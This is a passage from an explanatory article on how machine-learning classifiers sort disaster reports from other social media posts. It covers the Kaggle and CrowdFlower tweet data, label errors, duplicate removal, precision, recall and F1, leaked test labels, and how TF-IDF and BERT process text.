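# How reliably machine-learning classifiers pick out real disaster reports on social media, and why ambiguous language causes errors

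## What do these classifiers do, and what counts as an error?

A disaster-report classifier is a program that sorts short public social media posts into those that report a disaster and those that do not. Emergency agencies, relief organisations and newsrooms are interested in these programs because people often post about a fire or a flood before any official source does, but most posts are about other things.

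Much of the difficulty comes from words with more than one use. One Twitter user wrote "They sky was ablaze tonight in Los Angeles" and expected friends to fill their feeds with sunset shots. Another tweet passed on a police report, "Man shot before Brighton home set ablaze". Both are in the training data for a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. In Hugging Face's *kaggle nlp getting start*, an online copy of that data, the sunset tweet is labelled 0 and the house fire tweet 1. The organisers' description of the competition, reproduced on the web page *Kaggle Contest*, also features a tweet with "ABLAZE" in capitals. A human reader sees at once that the word is a metaphor, but a machine may not.

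### The screening chain

A classifier is normally one link in a chain that begins with collecting posts and ends with somebody's decision.

Twitter users alone wrote about 5,800 tweets a second on average, according to *Detection of actionable tweets in crisis events*, a review of the field by Kruspe, Kersten and Klan. Operators therefore first filter the stream by keyword, hashtag or place, and all of these filters lose reports. A keyword search misses people who describe the event in other words, and it lets in unrelated posts that use the same words, such as descriptions of a sunset. A search by place misses news desks and aid groups that post from elsewhere, and only about 1% of tweets carry coordinates. Classifiers cannot recover reports lost during collection, and their published test scores do not count these losses.

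The classifier then automatically gives each collected post a score and flags those that score high enough. Some systems sort posts further. The US standards institute, NIST, opened a research track in 2018 for programs that filter tweets by emergency topic, sort them by the response they call for and rate their urgency, according to its *Gathering Intel From Social Media for Emergency Response* (2022).

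Dozens of people may post about one burning building, so the next step groups the flagged posts. CrisisTracker, a platform tested during the Syrian civil war in 2012, grouped similar tweets into "stories" that volunteers could judge as a whole. The pipeline in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a topic model for a similar purpose, alongside classifiers that separate news from opinion and one type of disaster from another. *CrisisFake* (2026) describes a more automated system built on large language models (LLMs), general text models that follow written instructions. The system finds reports of damage, such as damaged buildings or broken gas pipelines, locates the damage, merges reports from nearby places and writes summaries for emergency services and news organisations.

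A human analyst checks the remaining posts before anyone sends a crew, issues a warning, publishes a story or decides to do nothing.

AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response), an open-source platform from 2013, joined most of these steps together. As *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (2013) describes, a user enters keywords, a crowd labels a sample of the incoming tweets, and the platform trains a classifier on those labels and applies it to the rest. People then use the sorted messages to make crisis maps, reports or decisions. OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, used AIDR during the Nepal earthquake and Typhoon Hagupit, according to *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016).

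It is hard to say how many agencies run a chain of this kind. Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025), in *Engage and Mobilize!*, surveyed emergency professionals in the United States and Europe in 2022 and analysed 153 responses. Over 75% of participants said their agency used social media daily or weekly, but much of that use involves no classifier. The most common purpose was public communication, with a third of the answers. About 24% of participants listed monitoring during an incident, and fewer than 20% listed continuous monitoring. Over 30% of the answers about tools mentioned Hootsuite or TweetDeck, dashboards on which a person reads and manages feeds. Dataminr, a commercial analytics service, was also named. Asked for the most critical barrier, 36% chose a lack of staff or management support, and 29% chose unverified information. The respondents were volunteers and more than a third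 worked in Portugal, so these shares are a rough guide to agencies elsewhere.

Some agencies use volunteers to make up for a shortage of staff. Route Fifty's *AI helps responders mine social media for public safety insights* (2023) describes a county programme with about 1,000 registered members, 45 of them regular contributors, who search social media during extreme weather for places that need a physical response. The county planned to add a tool called Citizen Helper to this work. Journalists do similar work by hand. In an earlier study cited by Purohit and colleagues, 24 European journalists monitored Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, and checked what they found with reverse image searches and Google Maps.

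In *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis*, Lewis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted 355 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that only 26 tried to apply language technology to a real-life situation. They could not establish how many of those systems crisis organisations had adopted.

### Four questions behind one label

People can disagree on whether a flagged post is an error because "real disaster report" can mean several things. It can mean that the post refers literally to a disaster, that it relates to an event under way, that its content is true, or that a responder could act on it. A post can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the next.

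A "real or not" classifier of the Kaggle kind learns to judge whether a tweet mentions a disaster literally. The label column in its training data records whether a tweet "is about a real disaster (1) or not (0)", and the other columns hold an identifier, the text, a keyword and the sender's stated location. No column records whether the event took place, or when. "Real" therefore means that the writer was speaking literally, not that anyone verified the event.

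Whether a message is relevant depends on the event and on who is asking. One headline in the Kaggle data, about an actress's near-fatal accident, is labelled 1 (real disaster). It does describe an accident, but an ambulance service could not act on it. Other collections tie the label to a named event. In *What to Expect When the Unexpected Happens*, Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo (2015) gathered tweets by keyword from 26 crises in 2012 and 2013. Crowd workers sorted about 1,000 tweets from each crisis into three groups: related and informative, related but not informative, and not related. Tweets in the second group refer to the crisis but don't help anyone understand the situation.

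Researchers do not agree on how to define these categories. Kruspe and colleagues compare definitions from seven studies. One study counts jokes and speculation about a hurricane as relevant, while another labels tweets without enough information "uninformative", which would normally include jokes. A classifier trained on one study's data would therefore make errors by the other study's definitions, even if it applied its own correctly. Kruspe and colleagues propose a nested scheme in which related posts mention the event, relevant ones also contain actual information about it, and informative ones contain information that is useful to the person using the system.

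The wording of a post may not show whether it is true, because an invented plea for rescue can match a real one word for word. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) points out that most automated reporting systems treat all posts as equally plausible once a classifier has accepted them. The paper adds a step in which an LLM receives the tweet and the US Geological Survey's estimate of the earthquake's impact at that location, then rates the claim's plausibility from 1 to 5 and states its confidence from 0 to 100. The estimate provides context but not proof, because damage in one street can differ from a regional estimate. Without a step like this, a false post that the classifier flags counts as correct in a test of literal meaning, although it may send a crew to an address where nobody needs help.

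A report of a real disaster may not give responders enough information to act. Another Kaggle tweet labeled 1, written from the top of a hill, includes the words "I can see a fire in the woods," but the writer names neither the hill nor the woods. In *From situational awareness to actionability*, Zade, Shah and colleagues (2018) interviewed and surveyed responders on what makes information actionable, and allowed for the answer to vary between responders. A police dispatcher and a relief planner, for example, need different information from the same post.

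Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, measured how much usable detail such posts contain. They took 1,651 tweets that human labellers had classed as requests or urgent needs and used GPT-4o, an LLM, to check each for six details: the location, the type of incident, any hazards to aid workers, the way in or out, what people need, and how many need it. No tweet stated more than four details, 18 stated four, nearly two-thirds stated at most one, and 410 stated none. The lead author's own answers on a sample of 60 tweets from three categories matched GPT-4o's on 356 of 360 judgements. A count of details is a crude measure, as Molek and colleagues acknowledge, since a responder without a location may be unable to act on the other five.

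Classifiers can be trained to judge relevance and actionability if they have labels made for those tasks. The system built by Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) makes the two judgements separately. It filters messages for informativeness, then tags the remaining ones using eight categories of actionable content. Judging whether a post is true usually requires evidence from outside the post.

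### Counting the errors

Once the question is fixed, a classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a post that it flags as a disaster report and that is not one. A missed report is a real disaster report that it rejects. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 posts, of which 100 are real reports. A table of its results, which researchers call a confusion matrix, might look like this:

| | Real report | Not a real report | Total |
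|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 false alarms | 120 |
| Rejected | 20 missed reports | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of real reports among all the posts screened, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real reports, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real reports that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. An analyst reading the alerts can judge precision by how many are real reports, but can't judge recall, because the missed reports are never shown to anyone.

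F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the figures above, the F1 comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier needs to do well on both to get a high F1. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts sorted correctly, is more misleading. The classifier in the table reaches 94%, but a program that rejected every post would reach 90% without finding a single report.

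The balance between the two kinds of error depends partly on the threshold, the score above which a post is flagged. If the table shows results at a threshold of 0.5 and the operator raises it to 0.8, the classifier might flag 70 posts, 63 of them real. False alarms would fall from 40 to 7, and missed reports would rise from 20 to 37. Precision would rise to 90% and recall would fall to 63%, but F1 would barely change, from 0.73 to 0.74, so an agency comparing the two settings on F1 alone would miss the difference.

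The same trade-off appears between models. Molek and colleagues gave several small LLMs 4,236 tweets about injured or dead people and asked them to pick out those with at least four of six details. 382 tweets qualified. Google's Gemma 3 found 355 of them but forwarded 2,017 tweets in total, a precision of about 18%. Alibaba's Qwen3 forwarded only 844, with a precision of about 34%, but missed 91 that qualified. Molek and colleagues prioritized recall because they considered a missed report worse than a false alarm in a disaster. A team with only two people reading the output might well choose Qwen3 because they would have fewer tweets to check.

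All of these figures depend on the mix of posts as well as on the classifier. Precision in particular falls as real reports become rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

### From keyword lists to language models

Lewis and colleagues trace the use of social media in a crisis back to the San Diego fires of 2007, when residents posted local news on Twitter. After the Haiti earthquake of 2010, responders received more than 5,000 text messages an hour at the peak, and volunteers did much of the sorting and locating. Early software such as TweetTracker, from 2011, collected tweets by keyword, hashtag or place. According to Lewis and colleagues, responders first used a Twitter classifier during a crisis after the Oklahoma tornadoes of 2013. Classifiers of that generation used the words and short word sequences in a tweet. AIDR could train one on as few as 200 labelled tweets, but its users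 had to train a new one for every category and every disaster, as *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017) explains. From about 2016 researchers turned to neural networks that represent words as lists of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. These separated related from unrelated tweets with around 80% accuracy, according to Kruspe and colleagues.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word according to the words around it. It has already learnt general patterns of language from a large body of text, and researchers adapt it to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on labelled examples. In *NARMADA* (2020), a system that sorts disaster tweets into needs, available resources and everything else, BERT turns each tweet into 768 numbers, and its weights change as the classifier trains. Other researchers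 trained BERT-style models on more disaster text before fine-tuning. *CrisisFake* mentions one such family, CrisisTransformers, trained on more than 15 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from over 30 crises.

Researchers then turned to LLMs. Lewis and colleagues found eight papers that used them or large multilingual models on crisis posts, all from 2024. By November 2026, Molek and colleagues were running seven LLMs on a single laptop, for use where a disaster has cut the connection to the cloud. Throughout these changes, researchers have continued to use keyword lists to collect posts. *Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards* (Gopal, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 250 studies published up to September 2023, and many of those still relied on keywords to collect their data, according to *How social media data and analytics are informing disaster management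 research* (2026), a press release from the European Geosciences Union. An LLM can sort posts from written instructions without labelled examples of the task, which researchers call zero-shot use. To find out how often it is right, they still have to compare its answers with labels that people assigned.

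## Where do the labelled posts come from, and can the labels be trusted?

Researchers need hand-labelled posts both to fine-tune a classifier and to test it, so every score they publish depends on those labels. The labels in the Kaggle disaster-tweets data come from CrowdFlower, a company that paid people small sums to do short tasks online. CrowdFlower released the tweets as "Disasters on Social Media". It later renamed itself Figure Eight and then became part of Appen, so the same data appear under three company names.

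### What the CrowdFlower workers judged

*How to solve 90% of NLP problems* (Ameisen, 2018), a tutorial on the website of the publisher O'Reilly, quotes CrowdFlower's description of the labelling job. Workers looked at over 10,000 tweets found by searching for words like "ablaze", "quarantine" and "pandemonium", and noted whether each one "referred to a disaster event", as opposed to a joke, a film review or something else harmless. In the file CrowdFlower published, each tweet is labelled "Relevant", "Not Relevant" or "Can't Decide".

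Kaggle told entrants very little of this; a copy of the competition text on Ecosyste.ms mentions only 10,000 tweets "that were hand classified". Gani and Chalaguine (2022), in *Feature Engineering vs BERT on Twitter Data*, noted that 99% of the tweets carry a keyword and that nobody had specified how the keywords were chosen. Based on CrowdFlower's description, the keyword is probably the search word that found the tweet.

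Two data archives trace Kaggle's competition data to CrowdFlower's set. Baselight, which hosts a cleaned copy of the Kaggle data, credits Figure Eight and its "Data For Everyone" page, and OpenML (2022) lists "Disasters on Social Media" as the competition's source. Both sets also contain 10,876 tweets, which Kaggle splits into 7,613 for training and 3,263 for testing.

Gani and Chalaguine report that 43% of the tweets are about real disasters, so a program that rejected every tweet would be right 57% of the time. The 43% depends on the search words used to collect the tweets, so it doesn't measure how common real disaster reports are on Twitter. Searching only for "earthquake" and "evacuation" would have raised it, and searching only for "ablaze" would have lowered it.

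According to CrowdFlower's description, "real" meant only that a tweet referred to a disaster. When Ameisen trained a simple word-counting classifier on the data, "Hiroshima" was one of the words that weighed most heavily towards the disaster class. This suggests that workers labelled tweets about the 1945 bombing as real. That is a reasonable reading of their instructions, but a duty officer alerted by such a tweet would call it a false alarm.

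Other people have since taken the label to mean more than it does. The competition's original title was "Real or Not?", and York University's *Project 53*, a student research project using the same data, aimed to separate a real tweet "from a prank or fake one". Dataquest's online course *Classifying Disaster-Related Tweets as Real or Fake* has the student play a data scientist fighting misinformation. The labels can't support either aim, because the workers did not judge whether a tweet was true.

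### Collections from named disasters

Academic researchers have mostly started with a disaster instead, collecting tweets about it and having people sort them by content. Three such collections appear throughout the literature.

CrisisLex has two parts. CrisisLexT26, which Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo built, covers 26 crises. Paid CrowdFlower workers labelled its tweets for informativeness, type of information and source, according to *Few-shot tweet detection in emerging disaster events* (2019). CrisisLexT6 is larger, with about 60,000 labelled tweets from six events between October 2012 and July 2013, including Hurricane Sandy and the Boston bombings. For this set, 100 CrowdFlower workers labelled tweets only as related or unrelated to the disaster.

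The way tweets are collected affects how many are relevant, as CrisisLexT6 shows. For each event, half of its tweets came from a keyword search and half from the affected area, whatever their content. *Semi-supervised Discovery of Informative Tweets During the Emerging Disasters* (2016) reports that most of the keyword tweets were related to the disaster and most of the location tweets were not. The study discarded the keyword half, reasoning that almost any tweet found with well-chosen keywords could count as positive. The Kaggle data also come from a keyword search, but 57% of the tweets are irrelevant because the keywords are less specific. A search for a named flood finds people talking about that flood, while a search for "ablaze" finds house fires, sunsets and song lyrics.

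CrisisNLP, the collection introduced in *Twitter as a Lifeline*, holds about 50,000 labelled tweets from 19 crises between 2013 and 2015. Volunteers labelled some of the tweets and paid workers labelled others. The labels give the type of information in each tweet, such as damage to infrastructure or offers of donations, and some concern health emergencies.

HumAID is the most carefully documented of the three. Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021), in *HumAID*, started with nearly 25 million tweets that the AIDR platform had collected by keyword during 19 disasters from 2016 to 2019. They could afford to have people label only a small part, so they cut the pile down in stages. For Hurricane Harvey, the numbers ran as follows:

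| Stage | Harvey tweets left |
|---|---|
| Collected by keyword | 6,384,625 |
| Posted during the event itself | 2,919,679 |
| Sent from, or by users in, the affected area | 1,481,939 |
| In English | 1,462,934 |
| Accepted by an automatic humanitarian classifier | 638,611 |
| At least three words long | 632,814 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 97,034 |
| Sampled for labelling | 13,229 |
| Given an agreed label | 9,164 |

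Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then gave each sampled tweet one of 11 labels. These include caution and advice, displaced people, infrastructure damage, injured or dead people, requests or urgent needs, sympathy and support, and "not humanitarian". Before starting, a worker had to label at least 6 of 10 test tweets correctly. Each batch of 30 tweets included 10 that experts had already labelled, and the system automatically approved the batch if the worker got at least 7 of those 10 right. A tweet kept its label if at least two of three workers agreed on it. CrisisNLP's *HumAID* page offers 47,868 of the labelled tweets for direct download and the other 29,328 on request, because Twitter's terms limited how many tweets a developer could share.

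These labels are closer to what a relief organisation wants to know. "Requests or urgent needs" identifies something that needs doing, unlike "disaster: 1". Few tweets are of this kind, though. Of HumAID's 77,196 labelled tweets, 2,619 are requests or urgent needs and 435 concern missing or found people, compared with 21,278 about rescue, volunteering or donations.

HumAID is also poorly suited to studying figurative language. An automatic classifier, with an F1 of about 0.77, discarded tweets it classified as irrelevant before any person saw them. Only 6,305 of the remaining tweets, about 8%, are labelled "not humanitarian", and all of them come from a disaster area during a disaster, so a tweet describing a sunset as "ablaze" would rarely appear. *Few-shot tweet detection in emerging disaster events* addressed a related shortage of ordinary posts by adding Sentiment140, a general collection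 of tweets, for a wider selection of non-disaster examples. The main reason to use the Kaggle data despite their faults is that they contain many misleading everyday uses of disaster words.

### Merging the sets and removing the copies

Because each group used its own categories and test tweets, nobody could compare their scores. *CrisisBench* (Alam, Sajjad and colleagues, 2021) merged eight collections into one. They are "Disasters on Social Media", CrisisLex, CrisisNLP, CrisisMMD (tweets with images from seven disasters in 2017), Disaster Response Data (events in 2010 and 2012), labelled tweets from AIDR, and two small sets on the 2011 Joplin tornado and Hurricane Sandy, ISCRAM2013 and SWDM2013.

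| Collection | Tweets at first | After matching labels | After removing duplicates | Share "informative" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrisisLex | 88,015 | 84,407 | 69,699 | 60% |
| CrisisNLP | 52,656 | 51,271 | 40,401 | 59% |
| Disaster Response Data | 26,235 | 21,519 | 20,896 | 71% |
| CrisisMMD | 16,058 | 16,058 | 16,020 | 72% |
| Disasters on Social Media (Kaggle's source) | 10,876 | 10,800 | 8,835 | 39% |
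| AIDR | 7,411 | 7,396 | 6,869 | 43% |
| ISCRAM2013 | 3,617 | 3,196 | 2,521 | 97% |
| SWDM2013 | 1,543 | 1,344 | 857 | 84% |

Experts first matched the labels by hand. For example, "building damaged" in the AIDR data became "infrastructure and utilities damage". This step removed 76 tweets from the Kaggle source set, perhaps including those the workers could not decide on. For the two-way split, "Relevant" became "informative" and "Not Relevant" became "not informative".

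That match is loose, because a tweet can refer to a disaster without informing anybody. The headline about an actress's near-fatal accident would become "informative" in CrisisBench, next to tweets that name a flooded street. The same problem affects CrisisLexT6, whose workers judged only whether tweets were related to a disaster. Such differences may be one reason a classifier trained on one of the collections does much worse on another.

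The duplicates were a bigger problem. People retweet, and they paste headlines with a word or two added. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a classifier can get the test tweet right by memorising it, which makes its score too high.

To find copies, Alam, Sajjad and their colleagues put each tweet into lower case and removed links, punctuation and user names. They dropped tweets of a single word and those that were then identical to another. For near-copies they turned each tweet into a list of counts, one for every word and every pair of neighbouring words, and computed the cosine similarity between two lists *a* and *b*:

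similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching counts and adds them up, and the bottom line adjusts for the length of the tweets. The result is 1 if the counts are in the same proportions and 0 if the tweets share no words. The researchers treated any pair scoring above 0.75 as duplicates, a threshold they chose after reading pairs at different levels of similarity. Two links to live coverage of the Queensland floods scored 0.788 and were plainly the same item. Two tweets about an explosion at a Texas fertiliser plant scored 0.744. They opened alike, but one went on to say that emergency crews were involved, and both stayed in the dataset.

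The rule can also remove reports of different events. For example, "two dead after house fire in Leeds" and the same sentence with York in place of Leeds each have 7 words and 6 word pairs. They share 11 of these 13 items, so their similarity is 11/13, or 0.85, and the filter would treat two separate fires as one. This hardly matters for training a classifier, since the second sentence adds no new information, but an agency that used the same filter to merge repeated reports in live posts could miss one of the fires.

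In the Kaggle source set, the filter cut 10,800 tweets to 8,835, a loss of 18%. Of those left, 3,461 count as informative and 5,374 as not. Since 43% of the original tweets were relevant, the filter removed roughly a quarter of the relevant tweets but only about an eighth of the irrelevant ones. This would be expected if people repeat news headlines more often than they repeat each other's jokes.

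The Kaggle competition uses the unfiltered set of 10,876 tweets. Unless the organisers kept copies of a tweet together when they divided the data, some test tweets have a near-copy in the training file. Competition scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, particularly for real reports. Alam, Sajjad and their colleagues recommend removing duplicates before labelling, which also avoids paying people to label the same text twice.

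### How often are the labels wrong?

Researchers can check the labels by having several people label the same tweets and seeing how far they agree, or by searching for individual mistakes.

Raw agreement is a flattering measure, because two people who guess will sometimes choose the same label. Researchers therefore usually report a kappa score:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

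Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. On average, two HumAID workers judging the same post chose the same label 64% of the time. Their kappa was 0.55, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 20% agreement. Across the 19 disasters, kappa ranged from 0.47 for the Sri Lanka floods to 0.65 for the Ecuador earthquake.

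Training the labellers may help. *Weakly-supervised Fine-grained Event Recognition on Social Media Texts for Disaster Management* (2020) used two trained annotators and refined their guidelines over several rounds. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.67 on 600 tweets about Hurricane Harvey, though they still disagreed fairly often. HumAID's crowd workers reached 0.55 on tweets about the same storm, but the two groups used different categories, so the gap is only suggestive.

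HumAID's workers labelled 109,612 tweets, but the researchers left out 32,416 of them (30%) because too few workers agreed on a label. This makes the published labels more reliable, but it also means that classifiers are tested only on tweets that people find easier to label, while a classifier in use has to score the excluded kind too.

Kaggle's files give one final label for each tweet but don't show how far the workers agreed, so checking the labels means reading the tweets. Christian Wittmann, one of the entrants, did this in 2023. Wittmann had fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a successor to BERT, and wanted to see where it went wrong. On the training data, the model made 196 false alarms and missed 553 reports, with an F1 of 0.877, which works out to a precision of about 93% and a recall of about 83%.

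The model made these errors on tweets it had been trained on, so they don't show how well it classifies new ones. Its scores on the hidden test data were lower. The errors are useful for finding bad labels, because when a model still predicts a different label after training on a tweet, the tweet's label may well be wrong.

Most of the false alarms turned out to be the model's mistakes, but many of the "missed reports" were tweets wrongly labelled as disasters. The tweets with this label in the training data include a Bible passage about the apocalypse, an advertisement for a Chevrolet Avalanche, a question about giving blood with a tattoo, and a complaint that begins "I waited 2.5 hours to get a cab". Wittmann read the supposed misses among the first thousand IDs and found about 80 mislabelled tweets.

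Kaggle numbers its training and test tweets in one series, so about 700 of those thousand are training tweets, and 80 errors would be about 11% of them. That rate may not hold for the whole set. The series follows the search words in alphabetical order, as seen in the IDs of the four examples (443 for "apocalypse", 794 for "avalanche", 1051 for "bleeding" and 1239 for "blood"), and words like "ablaze" may have given the workers more trouble than "wildfire" did. Wittmann estimated that, across the whole training set, at least 30% of the 553 misses had wrong labels. This comes to about 166 tweets, or 2% of the training data, and correcting them would raise the F1 by about 2.5 points.

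The 2% is best read as a minimum. Wittmann found these errors because the model's predictions differed from the labels, and a large model trained for several rounds will have memorised and reproduced some other wrong labels.

Some labels also contradict each other. Many people tweeted the headline "#FedEx no longer to transport bioterror germs in wake of anthrax lab mishaps". About 66% of the copies are labelled 1 (disaster) and the rest 0 (not a disaster). Wittmann thought the headline didn't describe a disaster, since it reports a change in company policy. Either about a third or about two thirds of these labels must be wrong. A duplicate filter hides the contradiction by keeping only one copy and its label.

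Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, describe a faster way to find suspicious labels than reading every tweet. They fine-tune a language model on part of the data, use it to score the rest, and rank those examples by loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits the recorded label. Loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that label, so a label assigned 90% has a loss of 0.1, and one assigned 2% has a loss of 3.9. People then check the examples with the highest loss first. On standard test collections, such as film and product reviews, a small share of the examples, those with the highest loss, contained a large share of the errors. To cover a whole training set, one divides it into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others.

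Wittmann's search was a rougher version of this method, because his model had trained on all the tweets it was checking. Running the method properly on all 10,876 tweets would take about a day of computing and some careful reading, and would give a much better estimate of the error rate than 80 tweets from the start of the alphabet. Chong and colleagues cite estimates of 1% to 20% for datasets in general, a range too wide to be much help in estimating the rate here.

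### What wrong labels do to a score

If some of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that gets every tweet right will lose marks on them. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and a classifier is right on a share *a* of the tweets. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels, its measured accuracy is

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The second term counts the posts where the classifier and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With 5% of labels wrong, a classifier that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect one scores 95%. A model can score higher than that only by matching some of the wrong labels.

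The known labelling errors in the Kaggle data only slightly reduce the best possible score. If 166 of the roughly 3,270 training tweets labelled as disasters are wrong, a perfect classifier would get an F1 of about 0.97 on that file. Wittmann's model scored about 0.85 in the competition. Unless there are many more bad labels than he found, most of the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 comes from the model's own mistakes.

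A classifier's mistakes are often related to mistakes in the labels, which makes its score harder to interpret. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 tweets, 430 are labelled "disaster", but 40 of those are figurative posts that the workers mislabelled. A perfect classifier flags only the 390 real reports and gets an F1 of 0.95 against these labels. Another classifier, which has learnt some of the workers' habits, flags the same 390 reports and 20 of the figurative posts. It gets 0.98 and ranks higher, despite its 20 false alarms.

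Chong and colleagues found that models can learn the labelling mistakes crowd workers really make, such as marking "advice" as a verb through confusion with "advise". Models began to reproduce these errors when they made up 5% to 15% of the training data. Earlier research had suggested that neural networks cope well with wrong labels, but most of it had flipped labels at random. Wrong labels in the test data usually made a model look worse than it was, but they could make it look better when the same systematic errors were frequent in both the training and test data.

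This probably explains why Wittmann's score fell from 84.6% to 84% when he corrected his training labels, although he had expected it to rise. He concluded that the hidden test data contain the same kind of errors, so a model trained on cleaner labels gives more answers that are scored as wrong. A later version got 84.3%, partly because he gave all the copies of tweets like the FedEx headline the majority label, even though he thought that label was incorrect.

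The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. A difference of 0.6 points on 3,263 test tweets is about 20 tweets, and fine-tuning the same model twice can easily change that many answers. For this reason, Alam, Sajjad and their colleagues ran each of their BERT-type models ten times with different random starting points. Wittmann reported single scores and could not see the test labels, so his corrections may have made the model better, worse or no different on tweets with correct labels.

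Bad labels can also lead people to choose the wrong model. Chong and colleagues added 5% label errors to a collection of film reviews and compared 25 versions of a model. The version that did best on the faulty validation data, the examples set aside for choosing between models, came tenth on clean test data, with an accuracy of 94.2%. With clean validation data, they would have chosen a version with 95.8%. Checking the examples with the highest loss led them to one with 95.1%. An agency that chooses a classifier by its rank on the Kaggle leaderboard runs the same risk.

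### The test labels are public

Entrants in a Kaggle competition upload predictions for the test tweets, and the site returns a score. The labels of those tweets are supposed to stay secret. *Natural Language Processing with Disaster Tweets*, a copy of the data description on Hugging Face, states that only the training file includes the target column, which holds the labels.

CrowdFlower, however, had already published the text of all 10,876 tweets with their labels, "Relevant" or "Not Relevant", and a copy of the file is on Kaggle. The match in size and the credit to Figure Eight leave little doubt that the file includes the test tweets. Anybody can therefore look up a test tweet by its wording and submit its label without training a classifier.

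Copying the labels is by far the best explanation for perfect scores in this competition. A classifier that uses only the words of a tweet has to give identical tweets the same answer, so it can't match labels that differ between copies. The test file very likely has contradictory labels like those on the FedEx headline, and if it does, no such classifier can reach 100%.

The same thing has happened on DrivenData, another competition site. In a discussion there titled *Leaderboard performance*, entrants asked how somebody had reached an error score of exactly 0. One replied that the data came from a public archive and that the leader had probably taken the test labels from it. Nobody in the discussion proved this, and Kaggle entrants who score 100% don't have to explain how they did it either.

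Because of the leak, the top leaderboard scores don't show what classifiers can do. Results from people who describe their method are a better guide, and they are much lower. Gani and Chalaguine report an accuracy of 0.84 for BERT on the competition data, close to Wittmann's scores. Even these results may be a little too high, because an entrant can submit many versions and keep the one that scores best, which gradually fits the model to these 3,263 tweets and the mistakes in their labels.

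## How is a BERT model trained to recognise a disaster report?

BERT has an accuracy of about 0.84 on the competition's test tweets, only four percentage points higher than a much older method that counts words and runs on an ordinary laptop. The older method is the baseline here because it shows how well a classifier can do without using context.

### Counting words

A word-counting classifier turns each post into a list of numbers, one for every word in the training data. Many systems weight the counts by rarity, a scheme known as TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency). If a word occurs in *n* of the *N* training posts, its value in a given post is

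tf-idf = tf × log(N / n)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in that post. Suppose "the" occurs in 2,500 of Kaggle's 7,613 training tweets and "ablaze" in 40. In a tweet that uses each word once, "the" gets a value of 1.1 and "ablaze" a value of 5.2.

Logistic regression then multiplies each value by a weight learnt from the labelled posts, adds up the results, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

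p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Words that occur mostly in real reports get positive weights, and words that occur mostly in other posts get negative ones.

The posts "The sky is ablaze, not the house" and "The house is ablaze, not the sky" contain the same words the same number of times, but the first describes a sunset and the second a fire. Their lists of numbers are identical, so the classifier has to give them the same probability, whatever weights it has learnt. Real posts usually differ in some words, which helps. A negative weight for "sky" would lower the score of most sunset posts, but also that of "smoke fills the sky over Brighton". "Ablaze" adds the same amount to the total in every post that uses it once. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well gives some context, but the pairs containing "ablaze" are the same in both of these posts.

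Weighting words by rarity (TF-IDF) makes little difference on the Kaggle data. Gani and Chalaguine found that plain word counts worked better than TF-IDF. Le (2022), in *Disaster Tweets Classification using BERT-Based Language Model*, found the opposite. Logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.802 with TF-IDF and 0.797 with plain counts.

Researchers still use word counts because they need little computing power. Jiang and Radenkovic (2026), in *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts*, trained a linear classifier on TF-IDF values for words and word pairs, using the 11 humanitarian categories of the merged CrisisBench collection. Its accuracy was 0.828, but its macro-F1 was only 0.658. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. About 59% of the posts are "not humanitarian", so accuracy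 depends mostly on that category.

### One tweet through BERT

*Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Disaster Tweet Classification for Public Safety* (Zisad, Chowdhury and Hasan, 2025) uses the tweet "On plus side LOOK AT THE SKY LAST NIGHT IT WAS ABLAZE" to show where word counts fail. The same tweet can also illustrate how BERT processes text.

Most researchers first clean the text, for example by removing links. Many also use the "uncased" version of BERT, which converts everything to lower case, so "ABLAZE" becomes "ablaze".

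A program called a tokeniser then splits the tweet into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words stay whole, and a word missing from the vocabulary becomes several pieces. If "ablaze" were missing, it might become "ab", "la" and "ze". The tokeniser adds a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end. It also pads short tweets to a fixed length, often 128 tokens, and marks the padding so that the model ignores it.

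Each token starts as a list of 768 numbers, the sum of three learnt lists. One depends on the word piece, another on its position in the tweet, and the third on which sentence it belongs to, which matters only when the input is a pair of sentences. Because position is included, the two posts about the house and the sky no longer give the classifier the same input.

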